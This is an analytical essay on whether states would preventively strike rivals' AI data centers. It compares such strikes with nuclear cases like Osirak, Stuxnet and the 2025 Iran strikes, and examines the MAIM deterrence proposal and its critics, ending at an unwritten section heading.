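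Whether the attacker needs to hit hundreds of targets depends on how concentrated the machines are. Epoch AI lists the largest AI data center of June 2025 at 300,000 H100 equivalents, about 2 percent of the 16 million that may have been running worldwide at the end of that year. If one country had half of the world's total, an attacker would have had to destroy at least 20 sites of that size to eliminate 75 percent of its capacity. The real number would have been higher because most sites were smaller, and one site can contain several separate buildings. Several dozen is therefore a reasonable estimate for data centers alone. Mazarr's estimate of hundreds is plausible if the attacker also has to hit power supplies and chip production, or wants to destroy nearly all of the country's computing capacity.

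AI compute may be getting more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than sales of new chips. The Ukrainian attacks on Yandex showed that drones can reach three data centers deep inside a nuclear-armed country within four days. Mazarr's argument is about scale, however. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites rather than three, and the target country would be fighting back after the first.

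Mazarr's second reason to expect little from a strike is that if superintelligence arrives through many small steps, in some fields years before others, losing any one training run may not set a country back far. This fits the arithmetic, in which a strike helps most against one identifiable model that is nearly ready.

Delaney is more willing to believe that attacks could work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments and cover attacks ranging from hacking to nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions a setback of years when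 discussing nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the country. Such an attack might achieve that delay, but it would not be a limited strike.

### What happened after Osirak

Nobody has bombed a data center to delay an AI model, so the best evidence comes from nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. For years many people treated the raid as the model of a successful preventive strike, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon ten years later.

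In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used newly available Iraqi sources to study the raid's effects inside Iraq. Before the raid, Iraq had a civilian nuclear program that might have drifted toward weapons, but no dedicated weapons program. Its reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and was under French and international supervision. The attack led Saddam Hussein's government to start a secret weapons program. Without the reactor, it turned to enriching uranium, which was slower and technically harder. The program was badly run, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

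Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the nuclear program had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza is a disputed witness, so his figures are best taken only as a sign that the program grew. Braut-Hegghammer's finding doesn't depend on them. The raid lengthened Iraq's route to a bomb but also made Iraq far more determined to build one, and no one can say which effect would have mattered more, because the 1991 Gulf War intervened.

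That war also showed how much an attacker can miss. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, American planners began the bombing with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors, working in a defeated country, were mainly responsible for ending the program.

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. They found such attacks more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests were very different, and when the target was highly autocratic. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they concluded that some attacks had delayed a program, mostly when it was still far from producing a bomb, but doubted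 that attackers could easily repeat these successes against more advanced programs. There are few cases, and many of the attacks took place during wars that would have disrupted the programs anyway.

### A reactor in Syria and a worm in Iran

Israel's raid on Syria in September 2007 is the most successful of the well-known cases. It destroyed a nearly finished building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. American intelligence said North Korea had helped build it. Syria cleared the ruins, put up another building on the site and is not known to have tried again. The delay became permanent because Syria had depended on foreign help for one large facility and was fighting a civil war from 2011.

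Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that American officials believed the sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Other experts were doubtful, because Iran replaced the machines and kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. Both views could be partly right if the worm mainly slowed the growth that Iran would otherwise have achieved, but nobody could observe that growth.

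### Iran after June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran and killed more than a dozen of its leading nuclear scientists. On June 21 the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collected the first estimates of the delay to Iran's program, which ranged from months to "many years".

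| Source of the estimate | Time | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | Perhaps a few months | Setback to the program |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | A matter of months | Resuming enrichment |
| The Pentagon, on July 2 | One to two years | Setback to the program |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Years | Rebuilding the three sites |
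| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Ability to build nuclear weapons |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country could be running a few centrifuges again within months and still need years to rebuild Natanz. Others conflict. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's findings contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" the program. Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* cites a CNN report that Israeli officials really expected a delay of only two years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the gap between American and Israeli assessments to different doctrines, assumptions and tolerance for risk.

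Before the strikes, American intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. It later settled on an estimate of nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report the Miami Herald published in May 2026. By these estimates, the strikes added about six months.

Those six months measure how long Iran would need once it decided to build a weapon, and the real delay may be longer. In May 2026, more than ten months after the strikes, the estimate was still nine months to a year. If Iran had been rebuilding as fast as it could, the estimate should have fallen. Either Iran held back, perhaps for fear of another attack, or it made progress that foreign intelligence agencies couldn't see.

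A second war began on February 28, 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Weeks of fighting before a truce on April 7 did not change the estimate. The Miami Herald's sources explained that American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, although Israel hit several important nuclear facilities. Some analysts also thought few major nuclear targets remained that could be safely destroyed. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

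The setback could be larger than these estimates. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran would find it harder to protect a rush for a bomb after losing much of its air defense. David Albright, a former inspector, said knowledge can't be bombed but "know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that killing scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that by August, officials and experts believed the attacks had slowed the program considerably but not eliminated it. The main worry was 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank. The Institute for Science and International Security thought between 265 and 287 kilograms might be buried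 at Isfahan and as much as 80 at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz.

No inspector has been able to check. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on November 19 that Iran had kept the IAEA out of the bombed sites since June 2025, and that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at an undamaged power plant. One enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

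So the strikes reduced Iran's capabilities but also made them harder for its enemies to monitor. In Bas and Coe's terms, the observer is now less likely to notice the final stage of a program, which gives it more reason to strike again on weak evidence. The attackers also faced retaliation. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar in 2025, and in 2026 it cut off shipping that carried about 20 percent of the world's oil.

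### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The most important difference is probably how quickly the losses can be replaced. A nuclear program needs equipment that few countries will sell, and Iran has to make its own centrifuges under sanctions and surveillance. AI chips are a commercial product that factories produce in growing numbers. Syria never replaced its one reactor, but a country that lost all its AI chips could recover its old level in nine months if it kept its place in the queue for new ones. A country cut off by sanctions from the best chips would be closer to Iran's position.

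Model weights, like Iran's uranium, can survive an attack on the machines that made them. But there are only 440 kilograms of the uranium, and Iran can't use the same kilogram in two bombs. A developer can copy weights as often as it likes, so inspectors who found one copy could never be sure they had found them all. But a saved model may be badly out of date a year later, while Iran can hide its uranium for years without it losing any value.

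Commercial demand would give the victim of a strike on compute an additional reason to rebuild. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq had to decide to spend more on a weapon that had no commercial market. AI companies would want to replace their data centers even if their government had no interest in a race, since more than a billion people use their products. They also own many similar machines that a government could redirect to its main project in an emergency. An attacker would also find it hard to hit only the dangerous project, because the same chips may be serving commercial customers such as banks.

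Braut-Hegghammer's finding may apply less well to strikes on AI compute. The attack on Osirak turned Iraq's half-hearted nuclear effort into a serious one, but a country that is already spending as much as it can on AI has less room to increase its effort. It would have more room if private companies had been leading the work and the attack persuaded the government to take over.

Fast growth can make a short delay more valuable as well as harder to obtain. Six months hardly mattered to Iraq's program, which ran for a decade without producing a bomb. If AI systems were improving themselves quickly, six months might be the difference between being slightly behind and being unable to catch up. An attacker who believed this might accept a delay that would seem pointless against a nuclear program. The attacks on Iran suggest that the attacker could still be arguing a year later about how much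 time it had gained.

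## How fear of a future disarming strike can motivate prevention

A state may bomb a rival's data centers because it fears that the rival's AI will one day expose its missiles to a disarming strike. This is the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep preventive strikes and disarming strikes apart. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the loss of a nuclear deterrent as perhaps the clearest reason for a war over superintelligence. The reasoning has four steps:

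1. A rival develops AI that greatly speeds up its military research.
2. With that AI, the rival learns to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable the systems that carry launch orders, or shoot down almost every missile.
3. The threatened state can no longer rely on retaliating, so it has no protection against a disarming first strike or against demands backed by one.
4. Foreseeing this, the threatened state attacks the data centers before the AI is finished.

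The attack in the last step happens before any of the events it is meant to prevent, so if it succeeds, nobody will know whether the rival's AI could have disarmed anyone.

Katzke and Futerman argue from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, without themselves claiming that AI will have this power. They conclude that those assumptions would also make an attack on the American project rational. The attacker would risk nuclear retaliation, but might think it could keep a limited strike from growing into a full war. They call such a strike "preemptive" because it would come before the AI exists, but by the usual definitions that makes it preventive.

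Hendrycks and colleagues describe two kinds of weapons a state might fear. Some would let a country dominate its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure. Others would defeat the deterrents themselves, through sensors that make the ocean "transparent", a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile defense that prevents retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons might knock out command centers especially quickly.

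Hendrycks and colleagues think that merely pursuing such weapons could tempt rivals to act while they still can. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It decided not to, so the precedent shows that governments can feel this temptation and resist it.

### Why disarming a nuclear power would stay hard

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AI that far exceeds human intelligence is unlikely to make cities invulnerable to nuclear attack. A threatened state would see the danger and respond, and many possible responses don't require advanced AI.

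| What the rival's AI would have to do | What the threatened state could do |
|---|---|
| Find every submarine and launcher | Build decoys, keep bombers in the air, hide submarines in large lakes |
| Disable command systems | Disconnect them from other networks, use code tables printed on paper |
| Stop every missile | Build missiles that change course unpredictably, deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them in |

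States already respond in this way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defenses.

Chance also helps the defender. If a general chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no one can predict the plan before the order goes out, however good their intelligence.

Fearon's main argument is that a disarming strike is so complex that the attacker couldn't be confident it would work. Suppose that the strike needs 1,000 separate things to go right, and that each has a 99.9 percent chance. If the chances are independent, everything goes right only about 37 percent of the time. The attacker could survive some failures, but a single missed submarine might destroy several of its cities. AI could improve the odds of each step. But nobody can rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy, and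 simulations would help only as far as their assumptions were right, so the attacker would have no good way of telling whether its true chance of success was 95 percent or 40 percent.

The victim can also repair a disabled command system, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished.

Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals or presidents, though he suspects that nuclear war would then be far from the biggest problem. He also objects that people can't usefully discuss policy if they may imagine AI having any power that physics allows. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear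 power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to call a disarming strike impossible, but a government would still have to risk its cities on an untested plan. An AI with a long record of being right about other things might persuade it to take that risk.

### What more sensors can't settle

Fearon's case rests partly on the work of RAND researcher Edward Geist. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist asks whether AI could give an attacker a complete picture of an enemy's nuclear forces. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubting it.

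An attacker's data may be false because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted a misleading report. To use such data, the attacker needs a theory about what to ignore. Collecting more data may not provide one, because the evidence for the theory could be false too.

The other is computational complexity, which describes how quickly a problem becomes harder as it grows. If sonar detects 30 objects and each could be a submarine, a decoy or a whale, there are about 206 trillion possible combinations, and ten more objects multiply that number by 59,049. A computer doesn't have to check them one at a time, and better sensors would rule many of them out. But every new piece of data has to fit with all the others, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than the available computing power, so the answer might arrive long after the submarines had moved.

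Lin notes two limits to this argument. The theory concerns the worst possible case, and an attacker may face an easier one. An approximate answer may also need far less computation than an exact one. A commander could win an ordinary battle with a rough picture of the enemy, but a rough picture would be less useful in a disarming strike, where finding most of the submarines isn't enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the more general objection that such arguments ignore the extra resources AI could use and how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth. Geist's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an attacker could be sure of a complete picture, but a weaker reason to think that no attacker will ever have a picture good enough to tempt it to strike.

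Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) describes his "fog-of-war machines" as combining AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same idea as a possible superweapon, because a state could use it to confuse a rival about what was happening. Both could be right, since the effect depends on who is deceiving whom. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), by a RAND team that includes Geist, recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception.

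The defender knows its own forces, so it can test decoys and jammers against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess which of them it will meet. Lin compares this with the history of radar, which exposed bombers until their crews learned to fly low, jam the signal and drop strips of metal to create false echoes.

### Whether the defender has enough time

Countermeasures work only if they are ready before the threat is. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warns that they may not be ready in time. The first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines will take about 11 years to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Research that uses AI can move much faster. At the rate of progress before AI, researchers would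 not have reached today's accuracy in predicting the structure of complex proteins until the 2070s. If weapons research sped up in the same way, an attacker might find weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them.

Generous and colleagues still think the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate if it prepared a wide variety of weapons, including designs it developed but never deployed. Preparing these weapons risks an arms race.

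The attacker would also need time to fund and build new sensors or interceptors and train people to use them. The danger would be greatest after the attacker's new weapons were ready but before the defender's countermeasures were. Some countermeasures, such as decoys, take much less time to build than a submarine. But a government that doubts it can keep up may look for a way to slow its rival down.

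### Acting on a belief

A government may attack even if Fearon and Geist are right. Kreps and colleagues write in their edited volume that an AI-enabled disarming strike may be a "technical fantasy", but that a government could still attack preventively if it feared a rival was close to being able to launch one. This follows from Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders expect of AI. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell the military power of AGI. He doubts that its government could control the message, because AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate to attract investment.

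In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst of these fears "trampling", meaning that a dominant AI power would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think it is not at all clear that AI can provide such an advantage. But a government that feared being trampled might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. A private project might also provoke this fear. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a private company's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

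An invented example shows how little confidence the fear requires. Suppose that a government puts the harm from being disarmed and attacked at 1,000, and sees a 20 percent chance that a rival able to do this would. It thinks a strike on the rival's compute has a 60 percent chance of preventing the attack, by gaining enough time to protect its missiles. It puts the expected harm from the rival's response at 13, as in the earlier example of a limited strike. If *p* is the chance that the rival's AI would make a disarming attack possible, striking looks better than doing nothing when

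*p* × 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 > 13,

which means *p* is greater than about 11 percent. A government that agreed with Fearon and put the chance at 5 percent would wait. One that put it at 20 percent would have a reason to attack, even though it thought the danger would probably never arise.

The rival can also try to lower the other government's estimate of 20 percent for the chance that it would use such a power. If that estimate falls by half, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could do this by making promises that carry a heavy penalty if broken, or by giving up the means to dominate anyone. They admit that promises may be hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today might not restrain a country that had become far more powerful, and its leaders' intentions might change. But an adversary needs less reassurance if it already doubts that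 the advantage is possible or expects it to be temporary.

If decoys and extra submarines could protect the threatened government's missiles as well as bombing would, at a cost below 13, the government would do better to build them than to bomb. A state that fears economic decline has no equivalent alternative to attacking.

Rendall and colleagues see other reasons to doubt that fear would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think governments might take a similar risk over AI, especially if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

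### Attacking the weapons that would deliver the strike

A planned strike on compute could set off crisis instability if one side had forces that it could use now but might lose by waiting. Most directly, the state whose data centers are in danger could preemptively strike the would-be attacker's bombers or missiles. Mueller notes that protecting an AI project can extend to such an attack.

To strike first, the defending government would have to see the raid coming, be able to destroy the weapons in time, and expect to lose less by fighting than by losing its compute. The force preparing the raid is the one exposed to attack. Suppose a government would lose 5 units if a raid destroyed its data centers. If it strikes the bombers first, it saves the data centers but loses 3 units in the fighting that follows. Striking first makes sense if the government thinks the chance of a raid is above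 60 percent, because its expected loss from waiting is then more than 3 units.

The calculation changes if the same bombers can carry nuclear weapons. If attacking them brings a 1 percent chance of a nuclear reply that would do harm of 1,000, the expected loss from striking first rises to 13, and the government does better to accept the loss of its data centers. But the state that owns the bombers may not trust its enemy to reason this way. Because part of its nuclear deterrent is sitting on runways, watched by a government that expects an attack, it may order the bombers to take off early. Exposed bombers have long posed this problem, and a state could reduce it by keeping its nuclear forces out of any plan to attack compute.

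Cyber units are harder to preempt. Bombing the building where hackers work may achieve nothing if their malicious code is already inside the data center. The defender can search for the code and remove it without harming anyone, but an attacker that notices the search may use its access before losing it. If that access reaches only data centers, the pressure to act is weaker than with nuclear bombers, because the attacker would lose a chance to delay its rival but not its ability to retaliate.

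### Deploying an AI system before it is ready

The leading state might also respond by using its AI too early. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race already creates pressure to develop superintelligence before adequate controls are in place. The threat of a strike could add to this pressure, because a developer that expects to lose its machines soon may see little point in further testing.

The compute is vulnerable to a strike, but that alone isn't a reason to deploy the system early. The developer can save the weights on a drive, and running the system on the same chips would not protect the chips. Early deployment makes sense only if the government expects a strike soon and believes the unfinished system could do something valuable before then, such as breaking into the attacker's command network or running missile defenses. If the attacker believes this too, it may fear that its own ability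 to retaliate could be lost in hours instead of years, and both sides could then lose something by waiting.

Governments may well expect too much of an unfinished system. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes a common pattern in which people first overestimate a new technology, then become less likely to look for its errors. Horowitz argues that states are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces if they lack confidence in their ability to retaliate, so the threatened state may also take risks with untested systems. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a precedent. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

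### Mistaking a strike on compute for a nuclear attack

An attack on several dozen data centers might look like the start of a more serious attack. This danger is greatest if the attacker uses long-range missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, because the victim may not know which kind the missiles carry until they land. Mueller warns that even a limited attack on a rival's military AI could look like preparation for war.

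The relevant force in this case is the victim's nuclear force, including the communications that carry its orders. With the numbers used in the strike-or-wait game, a victim that thinks there is an even chance the missiles are nuclear will launch if its own weapons are vulnerable. If its weapons are safe in submarines, it can wait to see what the missiles hit. A misreading therefore leads to nuclear war only if the victim can't tell whether the missiles are nuclear, finds a nuclear attack believable and could lose its ability to retaliate by waiting.

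In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, expected far more in a real attack, and he reported the warning as a malfunction. A strike on several dozen data centers would be harder to dismiss as a false alarm, because the missiles would be real and there would be more of them.

AI could make this kind of judgment worse. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated data, because there are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from. If officers trusted the system too much, they might not question a warning as Petrov did. The strike could also destroy computers that help interpret warnings, leaving the victim with less information when it needs it most.

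An attacker could lower the risk of its strike being mistaken for a nuclear attack by using slow drones or cyberattacks, hitting only a few sites and announcing its aim. Nobody mistook Ukraine's strikes on Yandex for a nuclear attack, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that bombed another nuclear power's data centers could not count on the other side recognizing the attack as non-nuclear.

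### A preventive strike against a disarming one

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Hendrycks and colleagues' argument as one about windows of opportunity for a "disarming preventive strike". That phrase combines two attacks that different states would carry out at different times. The threatened state expects its rival to be capable of a disarming strike in the future, so it attacks now, hitting only the rival's compute. Unless the rival needs that compute to retaliate, this attack is preventive rather than disarming, even if the attacker is acting out of fear for its own deterrent.

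The attacker relies on its nuclear deterrent while it strikes. In Katzke and Futerman's account, it can hope for a limited war largely because the United States would fear its nuclear weapons if the war grew. If it waited until AI had exposed those weapons, it would lose that protection. Bombing data centers would also achieve less by then, because the United States would already have its new sensors and interceptors.

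At that point each government would fear an immediate attack rather than a future one, and the weaker one might fire its missiles for fear of losing them. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon thinks this mutual fear is a more likely danger than a planned attempt to disarm a nuclear power, and he proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union endorsed the same idea in a 1990 joint statement, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, that gave priority to weapons that could survive an attack.

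## Which logic the proposals to strike AI projects rely on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is named after a nuclear standoff in which both sides have weapons that can survive an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues did not propose an equivalent for AI. They expect governments to hold back from a bid for dominance because a rival would strike first and wreck the project before it succeeded.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs the next. If the state that started one kept control of the result, its rivals' survival would depend on its goodwill, and if it lost control, nobody would be safe. Rivals would therefore disable the project rather than wait, and a government that foresaw this would not start one. The researchers call this situation the default because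 it needs no treaty, only governments that recognize their position. They don't expect it to last for decades, and hope it will leave time for agreements with inspections.

Fear of a rival that keeps control of its AI and fear of an accident are different reasons to attack. The first is the familiar preventive motive, and the rival can't remove it with a promise. The second fits only Mueller's looser definition of preventive attack, which includes removing a threat of any kind. It should also be easier to resolve by talking. A government would want to stop if it came to believe its own project might kill everyone, though persuading it would be difficult.

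### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the possible responses as a ladder, so that each side would know what the other might do next and be less likely to misread it.

| Step | What the attacker does | What kind of act it is |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers and their facilities | Intelligence gathering, which delays nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Steals weights or secretly spoils training | Theft, or hidden preventive denial |
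| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data center or its power supply | Preventive denial |
| Physical attack | Strikes a data center or power plant | Preventive denial strike |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI | Wider denial, or deterrence by punishment |

None of the steps short of broader hostilities targets missiles, submarines or the communications that control them, so the victim could still retaliate. Only the top step, broader hostilities, involves punishment. A government might, for example, threaten its rival's ports unless the rival abandons a project.

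Hendrycks and colleagues would rather states improve their cyberattacks than resort to bombs. They expect some cyberattacks to seriously damage a project with little diplomatic fallout. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But a developer who blames a ruined run on a software fault loses time without learning that anybody objected. Covert sabotage can therefore succeed as prevention while contributing nothing to deterrence.

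### An attack in the place of a reply

In mutual assured destruction (MAD), a government refrains from attacking because the victim would retaliate. A diagram by Hendrycks and colleagues compares MAD with their own standoff, in which a bid for AI dominance replaces the nuclear first strike and sabotage replaces retaliation. This comparison makes an attack on a data center look like retaliation, even though the other side has not attacked.

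A threat of sabotage is, in one respect, easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A government that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying the enemy's, which is a long-standing reason to doubt that it would retaliate. Sabotage delays something the government fears, which gives it a practical reason to carry out the threat. But a saboteur also has much more to lose than a state retaliating after a nuclear attack, which has little left to protect.

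Hendrycks and colleagues describe nuclear history in a way that suits their proposal but doesn't fit the events as well. They write that nations gave up pursuing a nuclear monopoly and turned to deterrence as they accepted that a bid to dominate "risked drawing a preemptive strike". But the American monopoly ended in 1949 because the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and nobody had attacked the Soviet program. After that, both countries held back because they expected retaliation if they attacked, not an attack if they got ahead. Some Americans wanted to destroy the early Soviet arsenal, and the government considered crippling China's program. These are the closest nuclear parallels to MAIM, and both times the United States let its rival catch up.

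The terms have been just as inconsistent. In the summary posted under the title *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), states "may preventively sabotage" one another's projects. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, also refers to "preventive sabotage". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME by the same authors as the summary, calls this act "preemptive sabotage". An article from CNAS (2025), the think tank where Stokes works, placed at one end of the AGI debate a "nuclear deterrent-like policy of military preemption" meant to ensure that no one can build AGI. That phrase combines deterrence, which succeeds if nobody has to carry out the threat, with a plan to attack before a capability exists.

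### MAIM without retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) cleared up part of this confusion in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics who said MAIM lacked the features of nuclear deterrence. They wrote that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because a state would disrupt a project when it saw an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They had compared MAIM to MAD to help explain it, but they saw a closer parallel in American action against Iran's nuclear program. They called both MAIM and that action "preemption".

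By Mueller's definitions, bombing Iran and bombing a rival's training cluster are both preventive. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so it could not have been about to use one, and the bombing was meant to keep it from getting one. A state that bombs the cluster is likewise trying to stop its rival from growing stronger.

Hendrycks and Khoja have an argument for calling sabotage preemptive. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the bid for superintelligence, which a state could consider an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defense. Suppose that a finished superintelligence would let its owner disarm every rival at once, that the owner would probably do so, and that nobody could stop the owner after the training run ended. The run would resemble an army massing on the border.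 A government watching it would have to choose between striking and being struck, so its attack would be preemptive in the ordinary sense.

The argument fails if any of the three assumptions is false. If the owner would only drive harder bargains, its rivals are in the same position as any declining state. If the owner would need another year to turn its AI into weapons, its rivals have a year to protect their forces or negotiate.

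Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of the timing also counts against the word. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt the project. That is a reasonable defense of the recursion as a line that rivals should not cross, but a danger months or years away is the typical occasion for a preventive attack. If Abecassis is right, the threat would be imminent, and rivals might find out too late to act.

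The same essay uses the phrase "preventive war" for what a country like Russia might choose if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to make such a war less likely. They seem to be separating limited sabotage from full war, a useful distinction, but one that concerns the size of the attack and not its timing.

### Objections based on the nuclear standard

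Some criticism of MAIM is weaker against a threat that doesn't depend on retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven conditions that they think make MAD work, and judged four to be missing from MAIM and the other three to be doubtful. A preventive threat needs only some of the seven.

| Condition for MAD | Does a preventive threat need it? |
|---|---|
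| A clear line that triggers retaliation | To deter, the rival must have some idea of what to avoid. To strike, the attacker can rely on its own judgment. |
| An attack that the victim can see coming | Yes. The attacker has to find out about the project in time. |
| Certainty about who attacked | No. The project is lost whoever stopped it. |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | No. The saboteur acts first, with its forces intact. |
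| Retaliation that almost surely succeeds | Partly. Sabotage needs a good enough chance of a useful delay. |
| Weapons that are hard to lose control of | No. Possible loss of control is one of the reasons to attack. |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes, to deter. A threat can't discourage a government that doesn't know about it. |

The objection about attribution shows how misleading the nuclear model can be. Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a state would punish if an untraceable swarm of AI systems attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody ever learns who the saboteur was. That is true for a government deciding whether to invest in a project that may fail. But they also say that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival can tell that the sabotage was deliberate, and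 preferably who was behind it.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that a state's ability to retaliate would survive an attack by AI systems. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on their article replied that MAIM is not about such attacks, and that sabotaging a rival's project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. This is a good answer, but it also means that the sabotage would not be a disarming strike, so the state that carries it out should expect to lose its own data centers in return.

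Mazarr makes the broadest complaint of this type, that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja could accept this description and deny that it is a fault, since they no longer rely on MAD's mechanism. But then they could not use the long nuclear peace as evidence that their own mechanism will work, and they still cite MAD's success, noting that it lasted even though reality strained its assumptions.

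Mazarr would replace the threat of attack with a formal promise by each country not to strike the other's AI. He would back that promise with better intelligence, enough investment to keep up, and a society able to absorb damage and retaliate in many ways, because he admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would refuse any voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They expect the threat of sabotage to lead governments to accept inspections.

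### Whether anyone would believe the threat

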